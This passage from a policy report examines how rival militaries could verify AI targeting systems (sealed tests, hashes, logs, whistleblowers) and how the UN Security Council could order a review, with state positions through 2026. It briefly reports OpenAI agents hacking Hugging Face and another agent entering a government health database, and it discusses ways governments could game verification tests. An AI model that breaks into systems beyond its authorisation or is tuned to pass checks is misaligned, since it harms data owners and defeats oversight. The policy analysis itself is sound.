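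Other instruments could be attached to the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to fingerprint the data entering and leaving a group of chips without a processor that both sides trust. Someone would still have to work out from the fingerprints whether the computing matched what the owner had declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for tracking chips, leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, which might be enough for a small military model.

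*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt to dangerous AI development. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which are worth about $500,000, would have to be in a monitored facility. Horinger has roughly 5,000 times that much computing power. A military could run a finished targeting model on fewer than 16 chips, so even this strict treaty would leave many weapons unmonitored.

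### Tests on a sealed computer

Suppose the Pentagon declares that its targeting software rarely mistakes an ambulance for a military truck. China would want to try the software on its own pictures. The Pentagon would not hand over the software, and China would not hand over the pictures if they showed its camouflage. A technique called confidential computing is meant for this situation:

1. Both sides read and approve a short testing program.
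2. The Pentagon supplies its model and China supplies its pictures, both encrypted.
3. The chip unlocks them only for the approved program, which runs the test.
4. The program releases one word, "pass" or "fail", and the chip signs it to show that nobody altered the result.

A result that says only "pass" or "fail" can be useful. If the test has 1,000 pictures and allows 20 mistakes, software with a true error rate of 1% will almost always pass, while software with an error rate of 3% will pass less than one time in twenty. If the software passed, China would learn that it was fairly reliable on those pictures, but not which ones it got wrong. The two sides would have to limit how many tests they ran, or China could collect separate results for snow, smoke and each type of netting.

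Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential tests with Anthropic. The method would be harder to use between two hostile militaries, because it depends on the chip being secure. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certificate, and in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in related Intel and AMD technology. Chinese and American officials would also be unlikely to trust chips from each other's countries.

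The alternative is a small computer in a guarded room. The inspecting side supplies and runs the computer, so it can trust the result. The side that owns the model guards the room, blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave, and inspects anything that comes out. This is clumsier, but it relies mostly on guards and locks, which both militaries understand.

Neither arrangement proves that the Pentagon brought the software it uses. It might bring a safer version, or one that its engineers had trained specifically for the test. The test also covers only the model, so a weapon whose model passes in the sealed room can still fail in the field if its camera is dirty or its map is out of date.

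### Proving which version was declared

A cryptographic hash can help with the problem of switched versions, and either government could start using one now without the other's agreement. A hash is a short string that a public formula computes from a file. With the common SHA-256 formula, changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the 64-character string from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 string.

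On the day of the declaration, Pentagon engineers would put the software, its settings and the test report into one file. They would add a long random number, so that nobody could identify the contents by guessing, then compute the hash and print it in the declaration. China could learn nothing about the software from the hash's 64 characters. If an accident happened two years later, the Pentagon could show the file to investigators, who would compute the hash again. A match would prove that the file had not changed since the declaration. If the declaration also included a separate hash of the test report, the Pentagon could show the report and keep the software secret.

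However, a government can hash a false test report as easily as a true one. It could also publish hashes for ten versions of a system and later reveal whichever made it look best, so each declaration should give only one hash per system. A hash also does not show which version was running on the drone that crashed. A sealed test would partly solve these problems if the testing program computed the model's hash and released it with a "pass" result. China could then confirm that the version that passed was the declared one.

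### Human approval and hidden programmes

Showing visitors a screen with an "approve" button does little to prove that a weapon needs human approval to fire. A sealed computer could provide better evidence by checking whether the weapon's code ever sends a firing order without an approval signal. However, this check would not detect a wartime setting that later removes the approval step, or an officer who approves everything.

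Records made at the time would be more useful after a disputed strike. The system could log each recommendation and approval, and include in every entry the hash of the one before. If the military published the latest hash once a month, it could not later insert a false approval among the earlier entries without changing that hash. It could disclose the relevant few minutes of the log to show how long the officer took to decide. Disclosure might expose secret operations, so a government would probably do it only when the accusation was serious. A dishonest military could also have a machine enter approvals in an officer's name.

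Inspectors depend mostly on what people tell them to find an undeclared programme. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees some of their employer's declarations in confidence and holding regular private meetings where anyone could report a lie to inspectors. Inspectors would also interview several people, ask them the same narrow questions, and compare the answers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94%, compared with 18% for a team of 20.

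A secret military team would have closer to 20 people, all loyal and closely watched, so 1% may be too high. Telling a rival about a classified project would also be a serious crime. The programme would work only if each government permitted its own weapons engineers to inform on it, which is hard to imagine soon. Intelligence agencies don't need that permission, and public tender notices sometimes reveal a project.

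*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check that a country is not doing forbidden research, but does not specify which research would be forbidden. Barnett is a little more hopeful, because few people in the world can advance the most capable models, and rivals might notice if several of them disappeared into a secret project. But ordinary engineers can build a targeting aid, and a secret project will need fewer engineers as AI does more of the programming.

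### How ready the methods are

Checks that need people and cameras could start soon, while those that need special hardware are further off. None of these estimates of timing was made for weapons.

| Method | Readiness | Cost or scale |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Could begin at once if the host allowed access (Scher and Thiergart) | No overall estimate |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Simple and with precedents, but of unclear effectiveness (Baker and colleagues) | Relatively cheap |
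| Secure processors attached to AI chips | Under two years to design and test one version (Scher and Thiergart) | $4.1 million in research grants in 2024 |
| Power sensors and cable taps | Technical problems still unsolved (Baker and colleagues) | Perhaps one device per chip, so millions |
| Security features inside AI chips | Present and next generations probably not secure enough (Baker and colleagues) | About $120 billion to replace 4 million chips |

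The two-year estimate dates from November 2024, so the two years have passed. In June 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* still described tamper-proof enclosures and monitoring hardware as proposals. This may be because the grants are a few million dollars, while a single large data centre costs billions.

AI could speed up some of this. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agent might one day inspect a rival's software inside a sealed computer, devise new tests as it worked, and then have its memory erased, which is impossible with a human inspector. Agents have become much better at long software tasks since 2025, but each military would still have to believe that the other had not tampered with the agent.

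### The comparison with New START

Even weapons that are far easier to count took a lot of work to check under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Twice a year, each gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with their locations and an identifying number for each. Each also notified the other, usually within days, when it moved, converted or destroyed one. By February 2023 the two had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, or almost six a day.

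Each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts opened its nose with the warheads under covers, and the inspectors counted the covered objects without seeing the warheads' design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections, according to the State Department. They could also exchange flight data from up to five missile tests a year, and the country that ran the tests chose which ones.

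Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, Russia refused to resume them, and in February 2023, amid the war in Ukraine, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits but stopped sending data, and the United States withheld its own data in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

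After inspections stopped, the United States could still see Russian silos and submarines by satellite, so it had a good idea of the size of the Russian force. But it could no longer look inside the missiles to count warheads. In its report on 2024, the State Department said Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year, but the department could not confirm this.

A targeting model would give inspectors nothing to count under a cover. The lists and notifications would be easier to adapt, with a hash in place of the identifying number. But software gets a new hash every time somebody changes it, while a missile can keep its number for decades.

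### Updates and partial checks

Suppose a government declares on 1 June that its targeting software has passed live trials, and on 2 June its engineers install an update that changes how the software recognises vehicles. The declaration is now misleading, although everyone who signed it was honest. The software can also behave quite differently without any change to its code, for example if an officer lowers the confidence required to recommend a target from 90% to 70%. At the pace of Maven's development in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, a system would have about four new versions between annual declarations.

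One answer is to make claims about procedure. A declaration such as "We repeat the trials after any update that affects targeting" can stay true through many updates. To check it, an inspector could ask for the hashes of the last four versions and of their test reports. If a report was missing or had the same hash as the previous one, the inspector could ask why. Publishing a hash on the day of every update would be riskier, because a burst of updates might reveal that a military was preparing for war. Both sides could avoid this by publishing the hashes in quarterly batches.

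A series of weak checks can expose a government that has to keep repeating the same lie. If each yearly check has an independent 20% chance of exposing it, the chance of exposing it within five years is 67%. But if inspectors use the same method every year and the government knows how to beat it, the chance stays close to zero. Using different methods therefore helps more than repeating one, even if none of them is very good. A weak check can also do harm if officials treat a pass as proof, which the people who negotiated the check will be tempted to do.

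An exchange of declarations doesn't limit any weapons, so each side can treat what it receives as one piece of evidence and keep using its own spies and satellites. The two militaries could first try a sealed test on a routine system, such as a model that predicts when lorries will need repairs. Neither side would lose much if the test leaked. The trial would also show engineers from both countries whether they could agree on where to run a test, which machine to use and what score counts as a pass.

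## The Security Council's power to order a review

The exchanges and checks described so far would all need both the American and Chinese governments to agree. The UN Security Council can sometimes act without their agreement, because any nine of its fifteen members can adopt certain decisions over the objections of the rest. Whether nine members could order a review of military AI research this way depends on a few articles of the UN Charter and on a dispute about voting that began before the Council first met.

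### What the Charter allows

No treaty specifically bans research on AI-enabled military systems, so a review would mostly examine lawful work. But the Security Council's main powers under the UN Charter depend on whether there is a danger to peace, and a country can endanger peace without breaking a treaty.

Article 24 of the UN Charter gives the Security Council responsibility for peace and security, which is broad enough for it to discuss lawful weapons. The article refers to later chapters for the Council's specific powers. The International Court of Justice advised in 1971 that the Council also has general powers, so a lawyer could argue that it needs only Article 24 to ask experts for a study. The Council would need a firmer legal basis to order a government to help them.

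Article 26 fits the subject best. It makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans for "a system for the regulation of armaments" and submitting them to the UN's members. Such plans would cover weapons that countries own legally, and a review could lay the groundwork for one. One difficulty is that a model in a laboratory may not yet count as an armament, though a targeting aid that firing units rely on probably does. The Council also has very little precedent to follow. It has never produced such a plan, and in October 1949 the Soviet Union vetoed French proposals for countries to report their conventional forces and let others check the figures.

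Under Article 47, a Military Staff Committee advises the Council on regulating armaments. It consists of the chiefs of staff of the five permanent members, or their representatives. They would understand the weapons, but American and Chinese officers would be helping to review their own programmes.

Article 29 lets the Council create subsidiary organs (committees, commissions or panels) when it considers them necessary for its functions. The article doesn't restrict their subject, but each organ has to serve a function the Council already has, so anyone proposing a panel on AI would still need to rely on another article, such as 24 or 26.

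Article 34 allows the Council to investigate any dispute, or any situation that "might lead to international friction", to determine whether it is likely to endanger peace if it continues. Lawful research could meet this test, for example if Washington and Beijing were accusing each other of preparing a surprise attack by autonomous drones. A general survey of how the two militaries test software would fit Article 34 less easily, because the experts would have to connect their findings to the danger of conflict.

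The Council's powers are greatest once it finds a "threat to the peace" under Article 39, because it can then impose sanctions or authorise force. The threat does not have to involve illegal conduct. In 2014, for example, the Council described the Ebola outbreak in West Africa as a threat to the peace. It could therefore describe military AI research the same way, but either the United States or China could veto the resolution.

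Either government could object that the UN has no authority over its laboratories. Article 2(7) of the Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except when the Council takes enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which contains Article 39. The objection is weak against a report based on published material, because such a report hardly amounts to intervention and it is hard to call weapons built for use abroad a domestic matter. It would be stronger against inspectors who sought to enter the laboratories.

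### Ways to ask for a report

The Council could ask for a review in several ways, and the easiest ones carry the least authority.

| Route | Votes needed | Who can block it | Must a state cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding resolution | Nine, with no permanent member against | Any permanent member, or any seven members who withhold their votes | Yes, as far as the text orders it to |
| Non-binding resolution | The same | The same | No |
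| Presidential statement | No vote, but all fifteen must agree | Any member | No |
| Council request for a report by the Secretary-General | Depends on whether the request is in a resolution or a statement | The same members who could block that text | Only if a binding resolution orders it |
| Subsidiary organ created by procedural vote | Nine | Any seven members who withhold their votes, and perhaps a permanent member | No |
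| Informal meeting or expert group | None | Nobody, though members can stay away | No |

Whether a resolution is binding depends largely on its wording. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Governments would therefore have a duty to answer the experts' questions if the Council "decides" that they must, but not if it only "invites" them to. A permanent member can veto either text, though it might let an invitation pass because it could ignore the invitation afterwards.

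A presidential statement is a text that the Council's president reads out on behalf of all the members. It needs unanimity, so any member can block it, but it suits a case in which Washington and Beijing would both tolerate a review and don't want to vote for one.

The Council set a useful precedent for asking the Secretary-General in December 1963, when it had him set up a small group of experts on South Africa. The *Repertoire of the Practice of the Security Council, Supplement 1959-1963*, the UN's official record of how the Council applied its rules, records that the Council defined the group's task and let him decide how many experts to appoint and whom. This arrangement would suit a technical subject, because the Council's diplomats are poorly placed to choose specialists in machine learning. But the Council made the request in a resolution, which any permanent member could have vetoed.

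The Secretary-General can also act without being asked. Article 99 allows him to bring to the Council's attention anything he thinks may threaten peace, and he could have his staff prepare a report first. He could not make either government talk to his staff, and he would antagonise two countries that can each veto a Secretary-General's reappointment.

Any Council member can already take the informal route. In an "Arria-formula" meeting, named after the Venezuelan ambassador who held the first one in 1992, a member invites experts to speak to other members outside the Council's official sessions. Several members could go further and hire specialists to write a public report. Nobody could veto it, but it would come from those governments, not the Council.

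### The same vote with two results

Suppose a draft resolution would appoint six experts to report on American and Chinese military AI research. Ten members vote for it, three abstain, and the United States and one elected member vote against it.

If the matter is procedural, the Council has adopted the draft, because it needed nine votes and received ten, and the United States has no veto on procedural matters. If the matter is substantive, the draft has failed, because the United States, a permanent member, voted against it.

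The Council held a pair of votes like this in February 2022. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2022) recounts that Russia vetoed a draft on 25 February that condemned its military operation in Ukraine, and that two days later the Council referred the situation to the General Assembly. Both times, eleven members voted for, Russia voted against and three abstained. Russia could not veto the second text because calling an emergency session of the Assembly is a procedural matter.

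The United States could also let the imaginary draft pass by abstaining. The Council would then adopt it by ten votes to one, with four abstentions, whether or not it was procedural. The Charter requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members" for substantive decisions, but since its first year the Council has treated an abstention as compatible with that requirement. The United Nations' *Article 27*, an official study of early voting, found 64 apparently substantive decisions between 1946 and 1954 on which at least one permanent member had abstained. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a page on a website about Council procedure, explains that a resolution can pass even if no permanent member votes for it. Nine of the ten elected members would then have to support it.

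A permanent member that dislikes a review can abstain without blocking it. China or the United States might do so if a veto would look like an admission that it had something to hide, although that concern has not often stopped either country from using its veto.

### The San Francisco statement

The Charter does not list which matters are procedural. While governments were negotiating it in San Francisco, the smaller countries asked how the veto would work. The United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and China answered in a joint statement on 7 June 1945, which France later subscribed to. The statement can support either side of the argument over whether ordering a review is procedural.

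Under one paragraph, a Council decision to "establish such bodies or agencies as it may deem necessary" is procedural. A panel of experts seems to be such a body. A procedural decision needed only seven votes at the time, because the Council had eleven members until 1965.

Two later paragraphs treat an investigation as substantive. The four governments argued that an investigation could begin a "chain of events" leading eventually to the use of force, so the permanent members had to be able to block it at the start. They said an investigation might involve hearing witnesses, sending a commission or simply "calling for reports". On that reading, the veto would apply to a panel that only collected statements, and perhaps even to a request that the Secretary-General write a report.

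The four governments also said that if members disagreed about whether a matter was procedural, the Council should vote on that question first, and the permanent members would have a veto there too. This is the basis of the "double veto". A permanent member first votes against treating the draft as procedural, which makes it substantive, and then votes against the draft itself.

In the hypothetical vote, the ten supporters would say that appointing six experts was procedural, and the United States would say that it was not. If the American vote decided this preliminary question, the draft would be substantive and would fail despite its ten votes.

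### How the double veto worked in practice

The first test came in June 1946, when the Council was discussing whether Franco's Spain was a danger to peace. An Australian-British draft would have kept the subject on the Council's list of open matters. Nine members voted for it and two, including the Soviet Union, voted against. The president, from Mexico, declared it adopted. The Soviet representative objected that the whole text was substantive because its preamble contained conclusions about the danger from Spain.

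The president then asked who agreed with his ruling that the question was procedural. Eight members did, one abstained, and two voted against. Security Council Report's *S/PV.49* identifies the two as France and the Soviet Union. The president concluded that their votes had overruled him, since the permanent members had to agree. The draft therefore failed, even though France had supported it.

In a text ordering a review, a sentence saying that American and Chinese research endangers peace would add nothing to the experts' powers, and it would give both governments a reason to call the text substantive.

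A case from May 1948 is closer to an expert review. After the Communists took power in Czechoslovakia, Chile proposed a sub-committee of Council members to hear evidence about the takeover. Supporters relied on Article 29, and under the proposal's preamble the sub-committee's work would not prejudge any later decision under Article 34. Eight members voted to treat the proposal as procedural, but the Soviet Union was one of two that voted against, so the president, from France, ruled that it was substantive. Four elected members challenged the ruling, but only six members voted to overturn it. The ruling stood, and the Soviet Union vetoed the sub-committee.

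The double veto failed in 1950, when the Council was considering a complaint from Beijing about an American "armed invasion" of Taiwan. Ecuador proposed inviting a representative of the People's Republic to attend. The Republic of China, which then held China's seat, voted against treating the invitation as procedural. The Council's British president still ruled that it was procedural. When he put his ruling to a vote, nobody voted for or against overturning it and nobody formally abstained, so he declared that it stood.

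The General Assembly had already tried to end the argument in April 1949, when it recommended that the Council treat 35 kinds of decision as procedural, including the creation of subsidiary organs. The permanent members discussed the recommendation in October but could not agree, because the Soviet Union would not change its position.

### Laos, 1959

The best precedent for a review came on 7 September 1959. Laos had complained of aggression by North Vietnam and asked for UN help. The United States, Britain and France proposed a sub-committee of Argentina, Italy, Japan and Tunisia to examine statements made to the Council, receive more documents and "conduct such inquiries as it may determine necessary".

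Time's *Asia Soothing Syrup* reported that the American ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, had months earlier assigned his staff to search the Council's records for a model of a resolution that nobody could veto. He presented the sub-committee as a procedural body of inquiry and avoided calling it an investigation.

Ten members voted to treat the draft as procedural, and only the Soviet Union voted against. The president, Egidio Ortona of Italy, ruled that it was procedural, and the Council adopted it by the same ten votes to one. Italy was also one of the four countries on the proposed sub-committee, so Ortona had a stake in the ruling.

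The members then argued about what they had done. The Soviet representative pointed out that all five permanent members had accepted the San Francisco statement, which gave each of them a veto over the preliminary question. The British representative answered that the rule applied only when there was real doubt, and that Article 29 left none. The American representative regarded the statement as mainly an expression of attitude, and said that a permanent member could not use the double veto on a matter described as procedural in the statement itself. The French representative said that each case had to be judged separately. In 1948 a French president of the Council had interpreted "investigation" in its widest sense and ruled the other way.

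The British reading of the rule is more sensible than the Soviet one. If any objection by a permanent member were enough to create doubt, that member could veto even an adjournment. But the Soviet Union had a good case about this sub-committee, because a body that makes whatever inquiries it thinks necessary is very hard to distinguish from one that investigates, and citing Article 29 does not change its task. The Soviet delegation called the resolution illegal and said that it bound nobody.

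No permanent member seems to have used the double veto successfully since, but none has formally given up the right to try. The Laos method has not become routine either. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* explains that the procedural matters listed in the Council's official records include adjournments, invitations and the order of the agenda. The list does not include the creation of subsidiary organs. The Council normally creates panels of experts through substantive resolutions, often together with sanctions.

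A review's supporters would therefore want a sympathetic president as well as nine votes, and they could wait for one because the presidency rotates every month. Under rule 30 of the Council's rules of procedure, a president's ruling stands unless the members overrule it. In the imaginary vote, a friendly president could rule that creating the panel was a procedural matter, and the United States would struggle to find nine members to disagree. If a hostile president ruled the other way, the ten supporters could try to overturn the ruling, but the early cases did not settle whether a permanent member can veto that attempt.

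The resolution's wording would also matter. A panel that summarised published documents and whatever governments chose to send would be easier to defend as procedural than one with the power to summon witnesses. The resolution could cite Articles 26 and 29 and leave out Article 34. But Laos is a weaker precedent than it looks, because only the Soviet Union objected and it was not the subject of the inquiry. The United States and China could both object to a panel on their research, and the other three permanent members might prefer not to create a method that could later be used against them.

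### When a party to a dispute must abstain

One limit on the veto in the Charter looks promising. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council makes decisions under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement and includes the power to investigate. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) quotes the reason for the rule, that no member should be "party, judge and jury at the same time". The rule applies equally to permanent and elected members.

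The rule applies only if three conditions are met, and each is open to argument. There must be a dispute, which usually means that one state makes a specific claim and another rejects it. The member must be a party to that dispute. The decision must be made under Chapter VI, since the rule does not apply to sanctions or other Chapter VII measures.

General anxiety about an AI arms race would probably count only as a "situation", so neither country would have to abstain. If an American drone ship sank a Chinese vessel and the two governments disagreed about the cause, they would clearly be parties to a dispute and would have to abstain on a proposal to investigate. Supporters would then need nine votes from the other thirteen members, and Russia, Britain or France could still veto the proposal. The investigation would also cover only the sinking, and experts could not easily extend it to the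 rest of the two countries' military AI research.

Members have avoided applying the rule since the beginning. In February 1946, Syria and Lebanon complained about British and French troops on their territory. Some members wanted to decide by procedural vote whether a dispute existed, because otherwise a permanent member could veto that finding and escape the rule. The Council chose not to vote on the idea. Britain and France eventually abstained voluntarily, while denying that there was a dispute.

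A year later Britain accused Albania over the mining of two British destroyers in the Corfu Channel. When the Council voted on a sub-committee to examine the evidence, the president held that the matter did not fall under Chapter VI, and Britain voted on its own case. The Soviet Union thought the proposal substantive but abstained, so the veto question never arose. Treating a panel as procedural prevents an interested state from vetoing it, but has the awkward side effect of letting that state vote.

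In 1951 Egypt argued that five Council members had to abstain on a complaint about its restrictions on shipping in the Suez Canal, because they had made similar complaints themselves. The five replied that only Egypt and Israel were parties and that a broader reading would paralyse the Council, and all five voted. In 1960 Argentina did not vote on its complaint about Israel's abduction of Adolf Eichmann, but its representative cited tact and declined to discuss the law.

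More recent practice has been no stricter. Lawfare's *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?* says the rule has been used sparingly and inconsistently. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft about Crimea, and no Council member said at the meeting that Russia had to abstain. Australia raised the rule only in October, during a debate on working methods.

In November 2022 the Council voted on a proposal similar to the review considered here. Russia accused the United States of supporting military biological research in Ukraine, which Washington denied, and proposed that a commission of all the Council's members investigate. Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained. It received only two of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto. But Russia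 and the United States both voted, even though one had made the accusation and the other was its subject.

Permanent members have an interest in not enforcing the rule, because each expects to be a party to a dispute one day. Elected members could insist on it, but since the Council's early years members have mostly preferred to avoid constitutional arguments. The invasion of Ukraine has revived interest in the rule. *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council* (Kato, 2025) examines how to interpret it in light of the invasion, and Security Council Report (2026) includes its revival among possible responses to the veto. For now, a plan that relies on Washington or Beijing abstaining because the Charter requires it is unlikely to work.

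### Getting into a laboratory

The Council's power to commission a report is much easier to establish than any power to send experts into a permanent member's laboratories. Experts can examine Pentagon budgets, Chinese tender notices and satellite images without anyone's permission, but they need permission to observe a test.

A binding Security Council resolution could in principle order a government to open its military AI research to review. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Council ordered Iraq to admit weapons inspectors and kept severe sanctions in place partly to make it comply. Unlike Iraq, the United States and China can each veto such an order. Even if one of them let an order pass, it could still veto any sanctions for disobeying it.

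A panel created by procedural vote would have no right of entry. If its supporters gave it one, they could no longer argue that creating it was procedural, because compulsory access, more than any other feature, makes an inquiry look like an investigation. The sub-committee on Laos did not need compulsory access, since the Laotian government had asked for help and wanted the members to come.

An American abstention would allow the panel to exist, but officials would still have to decide what to show it. The American restrictions on military contacts could apply if the panel included a PLA officer. Chinese engineers would need permission under the state secrets law before answering questions. Companies could volunteer only the information that their governments and military customers allowed them to release.

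Each government might still offer the experts something, such as a demonstration or a briefing on its testing rules, if it thought refusing would make it look worse than a cooperating rival. The panel could then describe what it had seen and what its hosts had declined to show. For example, it could report that senior Pentagon officials had explained how they review autonomous weapons, but it would learn whether they had ever rejected one only if the Pentagon chose to tell it.

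## What UN bodies have done on military AI and where states stand

The Security Council has held formal meetings on AI every year since 2023, but it does not appear to have voted on any proposal to examine military AI research. The General Assembly has passed resolutions on military AI over the objections of Russia and later the United States. At the Assembly's request, governments met in Geneva for three days in June 2026 to discuss the subject, but the United States did not attend. The United States has already rejected these much smaller steps, so it would oppose a review of American and Chinese research.

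### The Council's meetings

Britain called the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. According to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, the British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, predicted that AI would "fundamentally alter every aspect of human life". The Chinese delegate wanted to keep AI from becoming a "runaway horse", and the American delegate worried that governments would use it for censorship and repression. The Russian delegate doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI and wanted to leave the discussion to specialists.

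The United States called the next meeting in December 2024. Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) records 19 speeches in two hours and 12 minutes, or about seven minutes each. Governments had time to read out prepared statements of their positions, but not to question any technical claim, such as that a country's targeting software is safe.

In October 2024 all fifteen Security Council members agreed to a related presidential statement on how scientific developments affect peace and security. Switzerland, then an elected member, led the effort. The United States, China and Russia could all accept the statement because it was general and did not single out anyone's research.

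South Korea's Security Council debate in September 2025 came closest to a request for disclosure. Its stated aims, which appear with the UN transcript, included having governments share their approaches to developing and using AI, "including its application in the military domain". A government could do that with a one-paragraph statement of principles. Secretary-General António Guterres asked for more transparency and confidence-building, especially in conflict zones. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, told the Council that countries that distrust each other would need new verification technology before they could rely on an agreement about AI. He referred members to a brief on the subject from the Secretary-General's scientific advisers.

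The Council met on AI three times between September and November 2026. On 2 September it held an informal dialogue about using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts, a topic that leaves out who is building which weapons.

On 23 September, France, which held the Council's presidency, called ministers together to discuss the most advanced AI models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a blog post from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes the meeting as the Council's first devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The speakers included Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that another OpenAI agent had got into a government health database.

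On 24 November the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres called for common methods to evaluate and verify AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He described today's wars as proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting and said that governments must not use AI as an alibi to escape accountability. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) quotes him telling ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future".

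None of these meetings appears to have led to a resolution. They have made AI an ordinary subject for the Council, which matters because Russia questioned in 2023 whether it should be one. But countries can attend the debates without disclosing anything about their laboratories.

### The United States

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has given the clearest statements of the American position. At the 2025 debate he rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. In September 2026 he told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting, he also said that rapid progress was no reason to pause.

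His speeches were mostly about AI in general. American votes and absences are better evidence on military AI, and they show how quickly the US position changed. The United States voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on military AI in 2024, under Biden, and against the second a year later, under Trump. The second resolution's main new step was a three-day meeting. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American explanation that the text "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance.

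This suggests that Washington might not tolerate even a modest review. A panel that only summarised published documents would still go further than a meeting where diplomats exchanged views. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes a similar dispute at the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes every UN member. The United States opposed adding emerging technologies to the commission's agenda, so the commission could meet only informally in 2026, to discuss its working methods.

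The Trump administration is still open to some kinds of international checks. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. He has also accepted a dialogue and an incident channel with China. The administration seems more willing to take part when it leads the effort or can negotiate the terms directly. A Security Council panel would allow neither, though the United States could try to veto it.

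### China

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was much friendlier towards the UN at the September 2026 meeting. He called for international solidarity and equal attention to development and security, so that AI would benefit humanity and support peace. The NYU centre's blog post describes the American and Chinese speeches as answers from opposite positions. In 2025, China had proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI.

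China has also been more supportive of UN work on military AI. It voted for the General Assembly's 2025 resolution, attended the Geneva meeting, and supported a new UN process on military AI. According to Just Security, it also used the American absence to accuse Washington of weak oversight of its AI companies.

These positions require little of China. A general UN process would treat all countries alike and might take years to conclude. China also says it supports a treaty on autonomous weapons, but its narrow definition of "unacceptable" weapons would leave most autonomous weapons unrestricted. Just Security expects China to be cautious about constraints on its own military advantages.

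A review would require information that China has so far been reluctant to give. China did not join the call for information-sharing at the summit in Spain, and in its 2021 position paper on military AI it asked governments to exercise self-discipline in their research. Self-discipline leaves each government to judge its own research, whereas a Council panel would have outsiders do part of the judging.

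Fu's speech is therefore weak evidence of how China would vote. If the United States were certain to veto a review, China could support it without risk and let Washington take the blame. China's vote would be better evidence of whether it wanted a review if the United States had already agreed to abstain.

### Russia, France and Britain

Russia wants humans to stay in control of AI, with each government deciding how. At the September 2026 meeting, its deputy ambassador said that any international dialogue should be intergovernmental, inclusive and based on consensus. Requiring consensus would let Russia block any result it disliked.

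Russia is willing to discuss AI at the UN. It drafted a resolution on the UN's role in non-military AI, which an Assembly committee approved in late November 2026, as Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reported. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported a vote of 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected, so some governments that favour UN work on AI evidently did not want Russia to set its direction.

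Russia has opposed UN resolutions on military AI more consistently than the United States has, and voted against the General Assembly's resolutions in both 2024 and 2025. But it went to Geneva, submitted a paper, and said it could accept a dialogue if all the big powers took part. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that Russia's delegate strongly opposed binding measures.

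Russia's vote on a review might depend on whose research would be examined. In 2022 it proposed an investigation of alleged American biological research, so it might welcome a review that embarrassed the Pentagon. But it would also have to consider that a later panel could examine Russian drones.

France and Britain sound the most supportive. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said at the September 2026 meeting that AI should not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control it. He wanted countries to write common rules through the UN. France also argued that AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain, which would put AI within the Council's remit. The British foreign secretary asked for more transparency from AI companies and better preparation for accidents.

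In their reported remarks, neither minister asked governments to open their military research. A company that trains a large model for the public can publish its safety tests, and France and Britain can demand this without revealing their own weapons programmes. Both countries are developing military AI, so a Council panel with access to American laboratories would set a precedent for access to French and British ones.

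### Elected members

Some elected members have spoken more directly about war. At the 2025 debate, Pakistan's defence minister said that autonomous munitions had been used in the fighting between India and Pakistan that May, and warned of the danger they pose between nuclear-armed states. The Greek prime minister compared AI with nuclear weapons and said the Council had to rise to the occasion. South Korea, also an elected member, organised the debate and, with the Netherlands, sponsored the Assembly's resolutions on military AI.

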